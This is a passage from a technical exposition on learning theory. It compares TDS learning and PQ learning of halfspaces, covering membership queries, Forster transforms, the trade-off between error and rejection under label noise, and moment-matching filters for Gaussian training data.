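In March 2026, Alman and colleagues made the first substantial progress for arbitrary distributions. Their algorithm tries random directions until it finds a small region in which one of the halfspaces is almost constant. It learns the labels there, guesses the majority label elsewhere, and boosts the slight advantage this gives over random guessing. For any function of a fixed number of halfspaces, the running time is exponential in √d, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. No earlier algorithm for two halfspaces had an exponent that grew more slowly than d. The running time is still far from polynomial, but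 the reduction can no longer use intersections of a fixed number of halfspaces to prove that TDS learning at a fixed ε takes time exponential in d.

A polynomial-time algorithm for learning intersections of two halfspaces would weaken the hardness results for TDS learning only slightly, since they rest mainly on larger intersections. An efficient DNF learner would weaken them much more, because it would remove the evidence of hardness for conjunctions and halfspaces with a margin. It would also refute the assumptions about random k-SAT and local pseudorandom generators.

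Klivans and colleagues still described both problems as open in May 2026. But the age of an open problem is now weaker evidence of its difficulty than it was in 2021. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released 372 AI-generated mathematical results on one day in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been a central open question about the hardness of approximation. This weakens the case that two halfspaces are hard to learn more than it weakens the case for DNF formulas, whose hardness also follows from specific assumptions about other problems.

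## Can the learner avoid this hardness by choosing points to have labelled?

A learner can avoid this hardness for halfspaces if it can make *membership queries*, which are requests for the true label of any point it chooses. Klivans and colleagues proved in their 2026 equivalence paper that a learner with membership queries can PQ learn halfspaces in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and log(1/δ), for every training distribution. The conversion from PQ to TDS learning then gives a TDS learner that also uses membership queries. Without queries, both tasks are at least as hard as learning intersections of many halfspaces.

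The learner must make all its queries before it sees any test points. If it could wait, it could ask for the labels of a random sample of test points, and the task would become ordinary PAC learning on the test distribution.

Thresholds on the line show what queries add. Suppose the training points lie in [−1, 1] and all have label 0. A learner without queries must reject test points in [2, 3], because the threshold might be 1.5 or 4. A learner with queries can ask about 2, 4, 8 and so on until it gets a label 1, and then narrow the threshold by bisection. If the threshold is 1.5, the label at 2 is 1, so every point in [2, 3] has label 1. If the threshold is 4, the labels at 2 and 4 are 0 and 1, and the next query, at 3, returns 0, so every point in [2, 3] has label 0.

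### Estimating the boundary

In d dimensions, the learner has to find a direction. We start with a homogeneous halfspace, which labels each point x with the sign of w · x (+1 or −1) for some unit vector w. Rescaling a point to length 1 does not change its label, so we can assume every point lies on the unit sphere. The margin of x is then |w · x|.

The algorithm draws ℓ Gaussian points z₁, …, z_ℓ with mean 0 and variance π/2 in each coordinate. It queries their labels and computes

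ŵ = (1/ℓ) · (f(z₁)z₁ + … + f(z_ℓ)z_ℓ).

Multiplying by the label moves every point to the positive side of the hyperplane. The average in the direction of w is then the mean absolute value of a Gaussian with variance π/2, which is 1. Positive and negative values cancel in every perpendicular direction, so the expected value of ŵ is w. If ℓ is of order (d/γ²) · log(d/δ), then ŵ is within distance γ/3 of w with probability at least 1 − δ.

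The learner predicts the sign of ŵ · x, and accepts x only if |ŵ · x| ≥ 2γ/3. Since x has length 1, ŵ · x and w · x differ by at most γ/3. By the triangle inequality, this has two consequences:

- If the learner accepts x, then ŵ · x is at least 2γ/3 away from zero, so w · x is at least γ/3 away on the same side. The prediction is correct.
- If x has margin at least γ, then |ŵ · x| ≥ γ − γ/3 = 2γ/3, so the learner accepts x.

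### Moving points away from the boundary

An arbitrary training distribution may put every point extremely close to the boundary. The number of queries grows like 1/γ², so a tiny γ would make the algorithm too slow.

A linear map can enlarge small margins. Suppose half of the training points in the plane are at (1, 0.001) and half are at (1, −0.001), and the horizontal axis is the boundary. All margins are about 0.001. Stretching the plane vertically by a factor of 1,000 moves the points to (1, 1) and (1, −1), with margins of 0.71. An invertible linear map A turns a homogeneous halfspace into another homogeneous halfspace, so the estimation method still works. To query a point u in the stretched plane, the learner asks for the label of A⁻¹u in the original plane.

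The learner doesn't know the boundary, so it can't tell which direction to stretch. A *Forster transform* instead spreads the points evenly over all directions. It applies a linear map and then rescales every point to length 1, so that for every unit vector v, the average of (v · x)² over the transformed points is 1/d. Points distributed uniformly on the sphere have the same average. In the example, this average is exactly ½ in every direction for the stretched and rescaled points.

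An approximate transform, with averages of at least 1/(2d), is enough. Let p be the share of points with |v · x| ≥ 1/(2√d). For these points (v · x)² is at most 1, and for the others it is below 1/(4d). Therefore

1/(2d) ≤ p + 1/(4d), which gives p ≥ 1/(4d).

This holds for every direction v, including the unknown normal vector of the transformed boundary. With γ = 1/(2√d), the learner therefore accepts at least a 1/(4d) fraction of the points.

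Some sets of points have no Forster transform. If 90% of a set of points in the plane lie on one line through the origin, they still lie on one line after any linear map. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and Kane (2022), in *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Approximate Forster Transforms*, showed how to find an approximate transform or establish that none exists, in a number of arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on how many digits the coordinates have. If none exists, their method finds a subspace of some dimension k < d that contains more than a fraction k/d of the points. Klivans and colleagues then continue inside that subspace. After at most d steps, they have a subspace that contains at least its proportional share of the points, and the points in it have a transform.

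### How many rounds it takes

One round accepts only some of the training points, so the algorithm removes those and starts again with the rest. Suppose that a round works in a subspace of dimension k. At least a fraction k/d of the remaining points lie there, and the learner accepts at least a fraction 1/(4k) of them. The product is 1/(4d), whatever k is. After t rounds, the share of training points left is at most

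(1 − 1/(4d))ᵗ ≤ e^(−t/(4d)),

which is at most ε/2 once t reaches 4d · ln(2/ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, each round removes at least 2.5% of the remaining points, so 212 rounds (40 · ln 200 ≈ 211.9) are enough to leave at most 0.5%, or ε/2, of the training sample. The other ε/2 allows for the difference between the sample and the distribution. Keeping the difference that small takes on the order of d³/ε² training points, up to logarithmic factors.

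With δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof require about ten million queries per round in this example, or two billion in all. These constants are larger than necessary, as the variance of ŵ suggests that a little over 20,000 queries per round would be enough.

To classify a new point, the learner tries the rounds in order and uses the prediction from the first round that accepts the point. If none does, it abstains. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) uses a similar method in the plane, where a constant number of queries determines the labels of a constant fraction of the points, and repeating this determines most of the rest.

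A halfspace with an offset τ becomes homogeneous if we add a coordinate equal to 1 to every point, because w · x − τ = (w, −τ) · (x, 1). This raises the dimension from 10 to 11 and the number of rounds to 234. The learner now needs labels for Gaussian points (z, c) in the larger space, which it gets by querying z/c in the original space and reversing the answer if c is negative. When c is close to zero, z/c is far from the origin. On the line, before any transform, about one query in 157 is more than 100 from the origin.

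### Why the accepted predictions are always correct

With probability at least 1 − δ, every round's estimate is accurate, and the learner then makes no mistake on any point it accepts. This is more than PQ learning requires. Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan introduced the stronger requirement in the 1980s as *reliable and probably useful* learning.

The difference matters most when out-of-distribution test points are so rare that an ordinary PQ learner may mislabel them all. The learner with queries may reject such points, but it never mislabels one it accepts. It also doesn't use the test sample, so the same selector works for every test set.

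This appears to conflict with a lower bound that Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019) proved in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*. Their training points are uniform on the unit ball, and the learner may query only points in the ball. A learner that never errs and abstains on at most a fraction ε of the ball needs on the order of (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) queries. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is a billion, ignoring a factor that depends on d.

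In the proof, every query gets label 1. The learner can then be certain of the labels only inside the convex hull of the points it has queried, because for each point outside the hull, some hyperplane separates it from the queried points. A convex hull with few corners misses much of a high-dimensional ball. Even in a disc, the hull needs 26 corners to cover 99% of the area.

Queries outside the ball avoid this problem. An equilateral triangle drawn around the disc contains it, so if the triangle's three corners have label 1, the whole disc does too. In d dimensions, d + 1 points at distance d from the centre do the same, so d = 10 takes 11 queries. The algorithm of Klivans and colleagues may query at any distance, so the lower bound does not apply to it.

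### Why queries help less in testable learning

Lange and Qiao (2025) proved in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* that queries cannot make testable learning, which has noisy labels and no distribution shift, much faster than agnostic learning from random examples. For example, if a testable learner with queries takes time t on uniform data, then some agnostic learner without queries takes time polynomial in t.

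For example, on uniform data, a learner with queries can agnostically learn rules that depend on only k of d bits in time bounded by a polynomial in d times an exponential in k. If the learner must also test whether the data are uniform, the time rises to d raised to a power proportional to k, assuming that parities of k bits are as hard to learn from noisy labels as researchers believe.

Lange and Qiao's proof uses a procedure that aims to tell whether the labels in a sample follow a rule in the class or are coin flips. For every point that comes up, the procedure flips its own coin, remembers the result, and uses it to answer the learner's queries. It gives the learner only those examples whose labels match its own flips.

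If the original labels are fair coin flips, each example survives with probability ½ wherever it lies. The surviving points are still uniform, so the learner must accept, but its hypothesis does no better than chance on fresh examples. If the original labels follow a rule in the class, the surviving labels do too, and the learner must either reject or find an accurate hypothesis. The procedure can therefore tell the two cases apart without making any genuine queries. Kothari and Livni's method turns such a test into an agnostic learner.

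The same trick fails for PQ learning of halfspaces with noise-free labels, because coin flips don't give answers that all agree with one halfspace, as noise-free labels must. Klivans and colleagues present the contrast as a separation between testable learning and TDS learning, but the two results differ in label noise as well as distribution shift, and noise seems to matter more. Lange and Qiao cite a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman that queries don't help distribution-free agnostic learning either.

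Their theorem also doesn't rule out some benefit from queries. Testable learning of monotone rules on uniform data takes a number of random examples exponential in d, whereas agnostic learning takes time exponential in roughly √d. Queries might still close that gap, although Lange and Qiao conjecture that queries never give testable learners more than a polynomial speed-up.

### Can anyone answer such queries?

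The learner can ask about any input if the labels come from a computer simulation, but not if they come from doctors, because many of the queries would describe patients who could not exist. For example, if a coordinate records whether someone smokes, a Gaussian query may set it to −2.7. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) cites an earlier paper on this difficulty, *Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used*, along with several on queries that stay close to natural examples.

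The learner loses most of the benefit if it can choose only among naturally occurring points. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) shows that, for ordinary learning of halfspaces with an offset, choosing this way gives no substantial advantage unless the learner has exponentially many unlabelled points to choose from.

For PQ learning, queries within the support of the training distribution do not remove the hardness. In Kalai and Kanade's reduction from reliable learning to PQ learning, every training point has label 0, so the reduction could answer 0 to every such query. PQ learning of conjunctions, and hence of halfspaces, would therefore still be as hard as learning DNF formulas. This argument does not extend to queries outside the support, where the right answer depends on the rule that the reduction must compete with. Klivans and colleagues describe their queries as within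 the support in their introduction, but their formal definition allows any point, and their algorithm needs to query points outside the support.

When the data are bit strings, a learner has to query points that are not bit strings to predict without error. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that for each corner of the cube, some halfspace labels only that corner 0. If every answer so far is 1, any unseen corner might be the one labelled 0, so a learner that must never err has to abstain on all of them. They show that if the learner can query any point in space, polynomially many examples and queries are enough to learn halfspaces without false positives. Their algorithm does not run in polynomial time, and they ask whether a faster one exists. The algorithm of Klivans and colleagues appears to be one, if it outputs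 1 only where it accepts and predicts 1.

Unrestricted queries also require the stronger assumption that the true rule matches a halfspace at every point the learner queries, not just on the training and test points. If a linear rule is correct for realistic blood pressures but not for impossible ones, the labels for impossible ones may distort ŵ, and the learner may accept and mislabel ordinary patients.

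## Do the two models still match when no rule fits all the labels?

Real labels rarely follow a simple rule exactly. Even the best halfspace may misclassify a few patients, and some labels may be wrong. In this agnostic setting, an efficient learner of either kind can still be converted into an efficient learner of the other, but the two models no longer allow the same accuracy. A TDS learner's error can stay proportional to the noise, while a PQ learner that rejects at most a fraction η of the training distribution may have an error about 1/η times as large.

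The usual measure of the noise is the joint error

λ = min over rules f in the class of (Pr[f(x) ≠ y] in training + Pr[f(x) ≠ y] in testing),

where y is the label of x. A small λ means that one rule is nearly right on both distributions. It isn't enough for each distribution to have a good rule of its own. If all inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], the training labels follow a threshold at 0 and the test labels follow a threshold at 0.5, then each distribution has a perfect rule, but λ is 0.25.

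### Why λ appears in every guarantee

Without test labels, a learner can't measure λ or correct for it. Suppose the training and test inputs have the same distribution, every training label is 0, and the class contains the constant rule 0. The test labels may also all be 0, which makes λ zero. Or they may be 1 in some region of probability 0.01. Then λ is 0.01, because at every point in that region any rule gets either the training label or the test label wrong.

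The learner gets the same data in both cases. A TDS learner must accept, since the input distributions are equal. To keep its error below ε in the first case, it must predict 0 on all but a fraction ε of the inputs, so its error in the second case is at least 0.01 − ε. A PQ learner could do better only by abstaining on the region, which it cannot locate.

TDS learners can come close to this limit. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the standard guarantee as λ + opt + ε, where opt is now the smallest training error of any rule in the class. To achieve it, the learner fits a hypothesis h with training error close to opt. It then accepts only if no rule in the class disagrees with h noticeably more often on test points than on training points. Let f* be a rule that achieves λ. Up to small terms that ε covers,

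test error of h ≤ test error of f* + Pr[h ≠ f*] in testing
≤ test error of f* + Pr[h ≠ f*] in training
≤ test error of f* + training error of f* + training error of h
= λ + opt.

Since opt is at most λ, the total is at most 2λ + ε. Efficient algorithms achieve this guarantee for several classes under a fixed training distribution, including halfspaces with Gaussian training data.

### Ten points and one wrong label

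Goldwasser and colleagues constructed an example in which a PQ learner must do much worse. Each rule in the class gives label 1 to one point and 0 to the rest. With λ = 0.01, the example has eleven points. Ten of them have training probability 1% each, and the eleventh has the remaining 90%. Every training label is 0. The test distribution is uniform on the first ten points, and one of these, x*, has test label 1.

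The rule that labels x* as 1 makes no test errors and is wrong on 1% of the training distribution. Every other rule has a test error of at least 10%, so λ is 0.01.

The learner cannot tell from the data which of the ten points is x*. With noise-free labels, one training copy of x* with label 0 would rule it out, but here a rule may be wrong on 1% of the training data. For each of the ten points, the learner can abstain, which adds 1% to its rejection rate, or predict 0, which adds 1% to its test error on average over the possible choices of x*. Predicting 1 is worse, since nine of the ten points have label 0.

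| Points on which the learner abstains | Rejection rate | Average test error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 0% |

The two rates always add up to at least 10%, which is √λ. More data would not help, because this bound holds even if the learner knows both input distributions exactly.

Klivans and colleagues point out that a modified version of the example gives a lower bound of order λ/η for any chosen rejection rate η. One way to see this is to use k = 2η/λ points, each with training probability λ and test probability 1/k. The learner can afford to abstain on only half of them. The other half includes x* with probability ½, so the average error is at least

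½ · 1/k = λ/(4η).

The product of the average error and the rejection rate is at least λ/4, so at least one of them must be √λ/2 or more. For λ = 0.01, the average error is at least 5% when the rejection rate is 5%, and at least 2.5% when the rejection rate is 10%.

This bound doesn't apply to a TDS learner because it can reject the test set. It has to accept only when the training and test input distributions are equal. In that case x* has a test probability of 1%, so predicting 0 everywhere gives an error of only 1%. The PQ learner does worse because the wrong training label lies in a region that is ten times as common in testing, and the learner can't abstain on every such region without exceeding its rejection limit.

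The example also depends on every training copy of x* having the wrong label. Suppose instead that random errors flip each training label independently, with a probability that can vary by point but never exceeds 0.4. With enough copies of a point, the majority label will then be the right one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a learner can use a large separate sample to correct the labels of its n training points, then learn as if there were no noise. The separate sample has to grow like n², but the errors and rejections no longer have to be of order √λ.

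### Trading errors against rejections

With unlimited running time, a PQ learner can achieve an error of order λ/η. Rejectron, the PQ algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, needs only one change to do this. With noise-free labels, it searches for rules that differ from its hypothesis h on many test points and on no training points. With noisy labels, this search would exclude f*, which may differ from h on some training points. The modified algorithm therefore allows differences on training points, but gives each training point a moderate weight W.

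On the sample, h makes no more training errors than f*, so the two differ on at most twice the share of training points that f* gets wrong. When the search stops, no rule has a score above ε, where the score is the share of test points on which it differs from h minus W times the corresponding share of training points. Applied to f*, this means that

test error on accepted points ≤ test error of f* + 2W · training error of f* + ε.

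Each round removes at least W times as large a share of the test points as of the training points. The test shares add up to at most 1, so the algorithm rejects at most a fraction 1/W of the training points. Setting W = 1/η limits this fraction to η and gives an error of order λ/η.

The constants are worse for new points. If f* is wrong on up to 1% of the training labels and none of the test labels, Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee only an error of at most 28% and a rejection rate of at most 57%, even with unlimited data. Their choice of W requires the user to know how noisy the training labels are. Each round still requires the same slow search for the best-fitting rule.

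### The reduction with noisy labels

An efficient TDS learner can replace this search if it works for every training distribution and has error at most Aλ + ε for some constant A. Klivans and colleagues prove that a modified version of TDSBoost, their reduction for noise-free labels, turns such a learner into a PQ learner with error O(λ/η + ε) and rejection rate O(η + ε), where the user chooses η. The extra computation is again polynomial.

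TDSBoost runs the TDS learner separately at each node of its grid. With noise, a hypothesis accepted at a node may be useless. Suppose 1% of the training points have wrong labels, and one node receives exactly those points and half of the test points. The best rule then has 100% training error at this node, so the TDS guarantee there allows any test error. The algorithm could mislabel half of the test distribution because of noise in 1% of the training data.

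The modified algorithm prevents this with an extra kind of leaf. Let p be the probability that a training point reaches a node, and q the same probability for a test point. If p is at most ηq, the algorithm makes the node a leaf and abstains there. The q values of all leaves sum to 1, so the new leaves together add at most η to the rejection rate.

At every other leaf where the TDS learner accepts, q is less than p/η. If f* has training error a and test error b among the points that reach such a leaf, the leaf adds at most

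q · A(a + b) + qε ≤ A(pa/η + qb) + qε

to the overall error. Summed over all leaves, pa is at most the training error of f* and qb is at most its test error. The total is therefore at most Aλ/η + ε, apart from constant factors and the errors from the other leaves, which are of order ε as before.

In the ten-point example, suppose the first distinguisher separates the ten points from the eleventh. Then 10% of the training points and all the test points reach the same node. If η is at least 0.1, the algorithm abstains at that node, as in the last row of the table.

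Klivans and colleagues note two advantages over Rejectron. The TDS learner's error may exceed the best error by a constant factor, and its hypothesis need not belong to the concept class.

The assumption is still strong. If the training and test distributions are identical, including their labels, then λ is 2 · opt and the TDS learner must accept, which makes it an agnostic learner with error at most 2A · opt + ε. Parities are easy to learn in both models without noise, but such a learner would have to work even when a small share of the labels are randomly flipped, so no known TDS learner for parities satisfies the assumption of the noisy reduction.

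### What a round trip costs

A TDS learner built from a PQ learner can have an error as large as the PQ error plus the abstention rate at which the TDS learner starts to reject test sets. That threshold can't be below η.

Now start with a TDS learner of error O(λ) + ε, turn it into a PQ learner, and turn that back into a TDS learner. The final error is of order

λ/η + η + ε.

The sum of the first two terms is smallest at η = √λ, where it equals 2√λ. The round trip therefore turns O(λ) into O(√λ). The table omits constants and ε.

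| λ | Original TDS learner | After the round trip, η = √λ | After the round trip, η = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 2% | 10.1% |

The learner can't calculate √λ from its data, so the third column applies only if the user knows roughly how large λ is. If λ is at most ε², setting η = ε gives an error of order ε, so the loss is harmless.

Converting a TDS learner into a PQ learner raises the error from λ to λ/η, but no PQ learner can improve on that by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited time. In the distribution-free setting, an efficient TDS learner with error O(λ) + ε therefore gives an efficient PQ learner with error of the best possible order. Converting a PQ learner with this guarantee back into a TDS learner is only known to give error O(√λ) + ε, which is worse than the original, so all the avoidable loss occurs in this second conversion.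 The models are equivalent in that both conversions take polynomial time, but the conversions do not preserve accuracy.

A specific PQ algorithm may still do better than the definition of PQ learning requires when the two distributions are close. Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtained sharper error bounds for TDS learning by analysing their PQ algorithm directly than by applying the general conversion.

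### Noise in the training labels matters more

A bound of λ/η treats all noise alike, although only wrong training labels can mislead the learner about a region that becomes more common in testing. Chandrasekaran and colleagues split λ into λ_train and λ_test, the training and test errors of f*. (If several rules achieve λ, they take one with the smallest training error.) Their algorithm, Iterative Chow Filtering, works for suitable classes under a fixed training distribution. It has rejection rate η and test error at most

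λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε.

The filter removes test points until h and f* disagree on the accepted test points at most about 1/η times as much as they do in training. That training disagreement is at most λ_train plus the training error of h, which is close to opt. The proof accounts for the test errors of f* only at the end, when it replaces the labels of f* with the real ones, so the factor 1/η does not apply to them.

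The next table shows the bound for λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, without ε.

| Where f* is wrong | λ_train | λ_test | opt | Bound on the error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Test labels only | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1% |
| Training labels only, but another rule fits them | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Training labels only, and no rule fits them better | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 20% |
| Both equally, and no rule fits the training labels better | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 10.5% |

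The ten-point example belongs in the second row, because a rule that gives label 1 to some twelfth point fits all the training labels. It also shows that the bound can be nearly tight. At η = 0.09, a learner must accept at least one of the ten points, and that point is x* with probability at least 10%. A PQ learner that predicts 0 there has an error of 10%, close to the bound of 11.1%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether the bound can be improved in other cases, even by slow algorithms.

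### Multiaccuracy

The standard TDS guarantee has a flaw that λ alone doesn't explain. If the training and test distributions are identical, including the labels, λ + opt + ε becomes 3 · opt + ε, whereas ordinary agnostic learning requires opt + ε. Stavropoulos proposes a different benchmark, the *shift multiaccuracy error* of a hypothesis h. It is the largest value, over all rules f in the class, of

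Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] in testing − Pr[y ≠ f(x)] in training.

This definition uses no test labels. If the value is at most ε, then h disagrees with f* on at most a fraction λ_train + ε of the test points. Adding the test error of f* shows that h has test error at most λ + ε, without the extra term opt. This matches the lower limit of λ − ε from the first example.

The learner has to choose h differently to achieve this. Suppose the training labels are fair coin flips and the class contains the opposite of each of its rules. Every rule then has training error ½, but a hypothesis from the class disagrees with its opposite on every point. A hypothesis that flips a coin for each point disagrees with every rule half the time, so its multiaccuracy error is zero if the input distributions are equal. So the learner may have to output a randomised hypothesis. Stavropoulos shows that the learner can find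 one by calling an agnostic learner repeatedly, and that the known efficient algorithms for noisy TDS learning still work with this change.

Stavropoulos proves that the shift multiaccuracy error equals the largest amount by which the test error of h can exceed λ, over all possible labellings of the test inputs. A shift multiaccuracy error of at most ε is therefore equivalent to a test error of at most λ + ε for every labelling, so the new benchmark does not replace λ.

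The stricter requirement provably makes TDS learning harder. If the class contains the opposite of each of its rules, a TDS learner that meets the requirement with parameter ε gives an agnostic learner with error opt + O(√ε), for the same training distribution and with polynomial extra work. Lower bounds for agnostic learning therefore carry over to TDS learning. They did not carry over under the old definition because it allows a constant factor, which can make agnostic learning much easier. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, for example, a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve error 1.1 · opt + ε.

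These results concern TDS learning, and Stavropoulos does not define a version for PQ learners. The ten-point example shows why a better benchmark would not remove the factor of 1/η for PQ learners. In that example, the hypothesis that predicts 0 everywhere has a shift multiaccuracy error of 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, and no other hypothesis has a smaller error. So a TDS learner with ε below 0.09 must reject the test set, but a PQ learner with a rejection rate below 10% must accept some of the ten points.

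## For halfspaces with Gaussian training data, do the two tasks cost the same?

When the training points come from a standard Gaussian and the labels are noise-free, the known algorithms for the two tasks have running times of the same form. Both run in polynomial time for homogeneous halfspaces and in time d^O(log(1/ε)) for halfspaces with an arbitrary offset, where ε is the permitted error and, for PQ learning, also the permitted rejection rate.

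To get these results, researchers first found a TDS learner for Gaussian data and then turned its test into a selector. They did not use the general reduction from PQ to TDS learning because it requires a TDS learner that works for every training distribution.

### Homogeneous halfspaces and the disagreement region

Let w be the unknown unit vector that defines the halfspace, and let ŵ be the learner's estimate. Two homogeneous halfspaces whose directions differ by an angle θ disagree on a Gaussian point with probability θ/π, so a low training error means that ŵ is close to w. For example, if ŵ is wrong on at most 0.03% of the training distribution, it is within about 0.001 of w.

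The candidates for w are then the unit vectors within some distance β of ŵ. The *disagreement region* consists of the points that two candidates label differently. Moving ŵ by a distance β changes ŵ · x by at most β times the length of x, so all the candidates give x the same label unless its margin with respect to ŵ is at most β. The region is a thin wedge around the learned hyperplane, and checking whether a point lies in it takes little more than one inner product.

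A Gaussian point in d dimensions has length about √d, so the wedge has training probability about 0.8β√d. For d = 100 and β = 0.001, this is 0.8%. That is about 25 times the probability that ŵ disagrees with any single candidate, because the candidates tilt in different directions and the wedge has to cover the points where any of them disagrees with ŵ.

The same region serves both learners:

- **TDS learning:** count the test points in the region, reject the test set if they make up more than ¾ε of the sample, and otherwise accept and predict with ŵ.
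- **PQ learning:** predict with ŵ outside the region, and abstain on every point inside it.

Since w is one of the candidates, ŵ is right everywhere outside the region. The TDS learner's error is therefore at most the share of test points in the region, and the PQ learner makes no mistakes on the points it accepts. If β is small enough, the region has training probability at most ε/2. This ensures that the TDS learner accepts when the two distributions are equal, and it limits the PQ learner's rejection rate.

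Klivans and colleagues gave the TDS version in the first paper on TDS learning, and Goel and colleagues pointed out that it already contained the PQ learner. The selector needs no test data because the region depends only on the training sample.

Both learners run in polynomial time. Without label noise, linear programming finds a halfspace that fits the training data, and β has to be of order ε/√d. A β of this size requires on the order of d^1.5/ε training points, up to logarithmic factors. The published proof has a smaller β and uses about (d/ε)^1.5 points.

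Klivans and colleagues also state the method for other concept classes. The candidates are then all the rules that differ from the learned one on at most a fraction ε′ of the training distribution. The method works if some achievable ε′ gives a region of probability at most ε/2 and an algorithm can tell which points lie in it. Research on active learning, where the learner chooses which points to have labelled, had already studied the size of such regions.

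### When the training labels hide the direction

Now suppose the halfspace has an offset τ, so that x has label 1 if w · x ≥ τ and label 0 otherwise. If d = 100 and τ = 10, a Gaussian point has label 1 with probability about 10⁻²³, so every training label is 0 and the sample contains no information about w.

The disagreement region now contains nearly half of the training distribution, so a PQ learner can't abstain on all of it. About 48% of Gaussian points in 100 dimensions have length greater than 10, and each of them gets label 1 from the halfspace with offset 10 whose normal vector points toward it. Klivans and colleagues show that the disagreement method needs exponentially many samples in this case.

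No other selector that ignores the test data works here either. With a rejection rate of 1%, it must accept about 98% of the training points with norm greater than 10. Suppose every test point equals one such point x, chosen at random. The label of x is 1 if the halfspace's normal vector points towards x and its offset is 10, and 0 if the offset is much larger. The training labels are all 0 in both cases, so any prediction at x is wrong in one of them.

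A single test point at 10w is not suspicious, since it is about as long as a typical training point. But if 5% of the test distribution lies at 10w, the mean of (w · x)² is at least 5, which is suspicious because for Gaussian points it is 1 in every direction.

### Comparing moments

The TDS learner for general halfspaces begins by checking how rare the rarer training label is.

If both labels are reasonably common, it estimates w and τ and then uses a disagreement region as before. To estimate w, it averages the training points multiplied by their labels (+1 or −1), as the learner with membership queries did, but it needs no queries because the training points are already Gaussian. In expectation, this average is a vector in the direction of w with length √(2/π) · e^(−τ²/2), which is 0.8 for τ = 0 but only 0.009 for τ = 3. For d = 100, estimating w to within 0.1 takes about 16,000 points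 when τ = 0 and 130 million when τ = 3.

The number of points grows like e^(τ²). If each label has probability at least some fixed power of ε, then τ² is at most of order log(1/ε), so e^(τ²) is polynomial in 1/ε and this case takes polynomial time. To make the estimate more reliable, Goel and colleagues recompute it on fresh samples and keep the one with the smallest total distance to the others. If at least three quarters of the estimates are within β of the truth, the chosen one is within 5β of it.

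If one label is too rare for this, the learner predicts the common label everywhere. Suppose the common label is 0. The test error is then the probability that w · x ≥ τ for a test point, and the learner has to bound it without knowing w. For any even k, Markov's inequality gives

Pr[w · x ≥ τ] ≤ (mean of (w · x)ᵏ) / τᵏ.

(w · x)ᵏ expands into products of k coordinates of x, so for any fixed w its mean depends only on the moments of the test distribution. If these equal the Gaussian moments, the mean is 1 · 3 · 5 ⋯ (k − 1), whatever w is. The learner therefore compares every moment up to degree k with its Gaussian value and rejects the test set if any differs noticeably. If it accepts, few test points lie far out in any direction, including the unknown one.

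The table shows what each degree achieves for d = 100 and a test error of 1%, ignoring sampling error. The third column gives the smallest offset at which the bound is at most 1%.

| Degree k | Gaussian mean of (w · x)ᵏ | Smallest offset | Frequency of label 1 at that offset | Moments to compare |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 5,150 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 1 in 63,000 | 4.6 million |
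| 6 | 15 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,800 | 1.7 billion |
| 8 | 105 | 3.2 | 1 in 1,400 | 350 billion |

For smaller offsets, the learner has to find w from the training labels, so label 1 must not be too rare. With degree 2, neither method is practical for a wide range of offsets.

At a fixed degree, the smallest offset grows like (1/ε)^(1/k), and the training points needed to find w grow exponentially in its square. The degree must therefore grow as ε shrinks, but only slowly. The Gaussian mean is at most k^(k/2), so for τ² ≥ 4k the bound is at most

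(k/τ²)^(k/2) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ,

which is below ε once k exceeds log₂(1/ε). There are about dᵏ moments to compare, which gives the running time d^O(log(1/ε)).

### From a failed test to a filter

A failed comparison shows that some moment doesn't match, but not which points to reject. Goel and colleagues note that it is unclear how to efficiently remove test points until every moment matches, and that doing so may require discarding a constant fraction of the ordinary points.

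They instead use a weaker condition, which requires that for every polynomial p of degree at most k, the mean of p(x)² over the test distribution, with rejected points counted as zero, is at most a fixed multiple of its mean over the training distribution. This is enough because Markov's inequality requires only an upper bound on the mean of (w · x)ᵏ, so moments that are too small are not a problem.

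This condition is also easier to reach by removing points than an exact match of moments is. Each removal can only lower the mean of p(x)², for every polynomial p, so removing points to meet the condition for one polynomial never breaks it for another. When moments have to match exactly, a removal that corrects one moment may make another worse.

Let R = 1/η, where η is the permitted rejection rate, and scale every polynomial so that p(x)² has mean 1 on the training distribution. Apart from allowances for sampling error, the filter works as follows:

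1. Remove test points at which some scaled polynomial takes an enormous value, one that training points almost never reach.
2. Find the scaled polynomial p for which p(x)² has the largest mean on the remaining test points, still dividing by the original number of points.
3. If this mean is at most R, stop.
4. Otherwise find the lowest cutoff t such that the remaining test points with p(x)² > t make up at least R times as large a share of the test sample as such points do of the training sample. Remove them, store p and t, and return to step 2.

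The selector rejects a new point if the point is extreme in the sense of step 1 or exceeds any stored cutoff.

Step 2 is a standard calculation, even though there are infinitely many polynomials to consider. Each polynomial p is determined by its coefficients, one for each product of up to k coordinates, and the mean of p(x)² is a quadratic function of these coefficients. The maximum comes from the leading eigenvector of a matrix with about dᵏ rows, which is why the method is called *spectral* outlier removal.

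A suitable cutoff always exists in step 4. The mean of p(x)² equals the area under the curve that plots the share of points with p(x)² > t against t. If the test curve were below R times the training curve everywhere, the area under it would be less than R, and the filter would have stopped in step 3.

### Why the filter loses few training points

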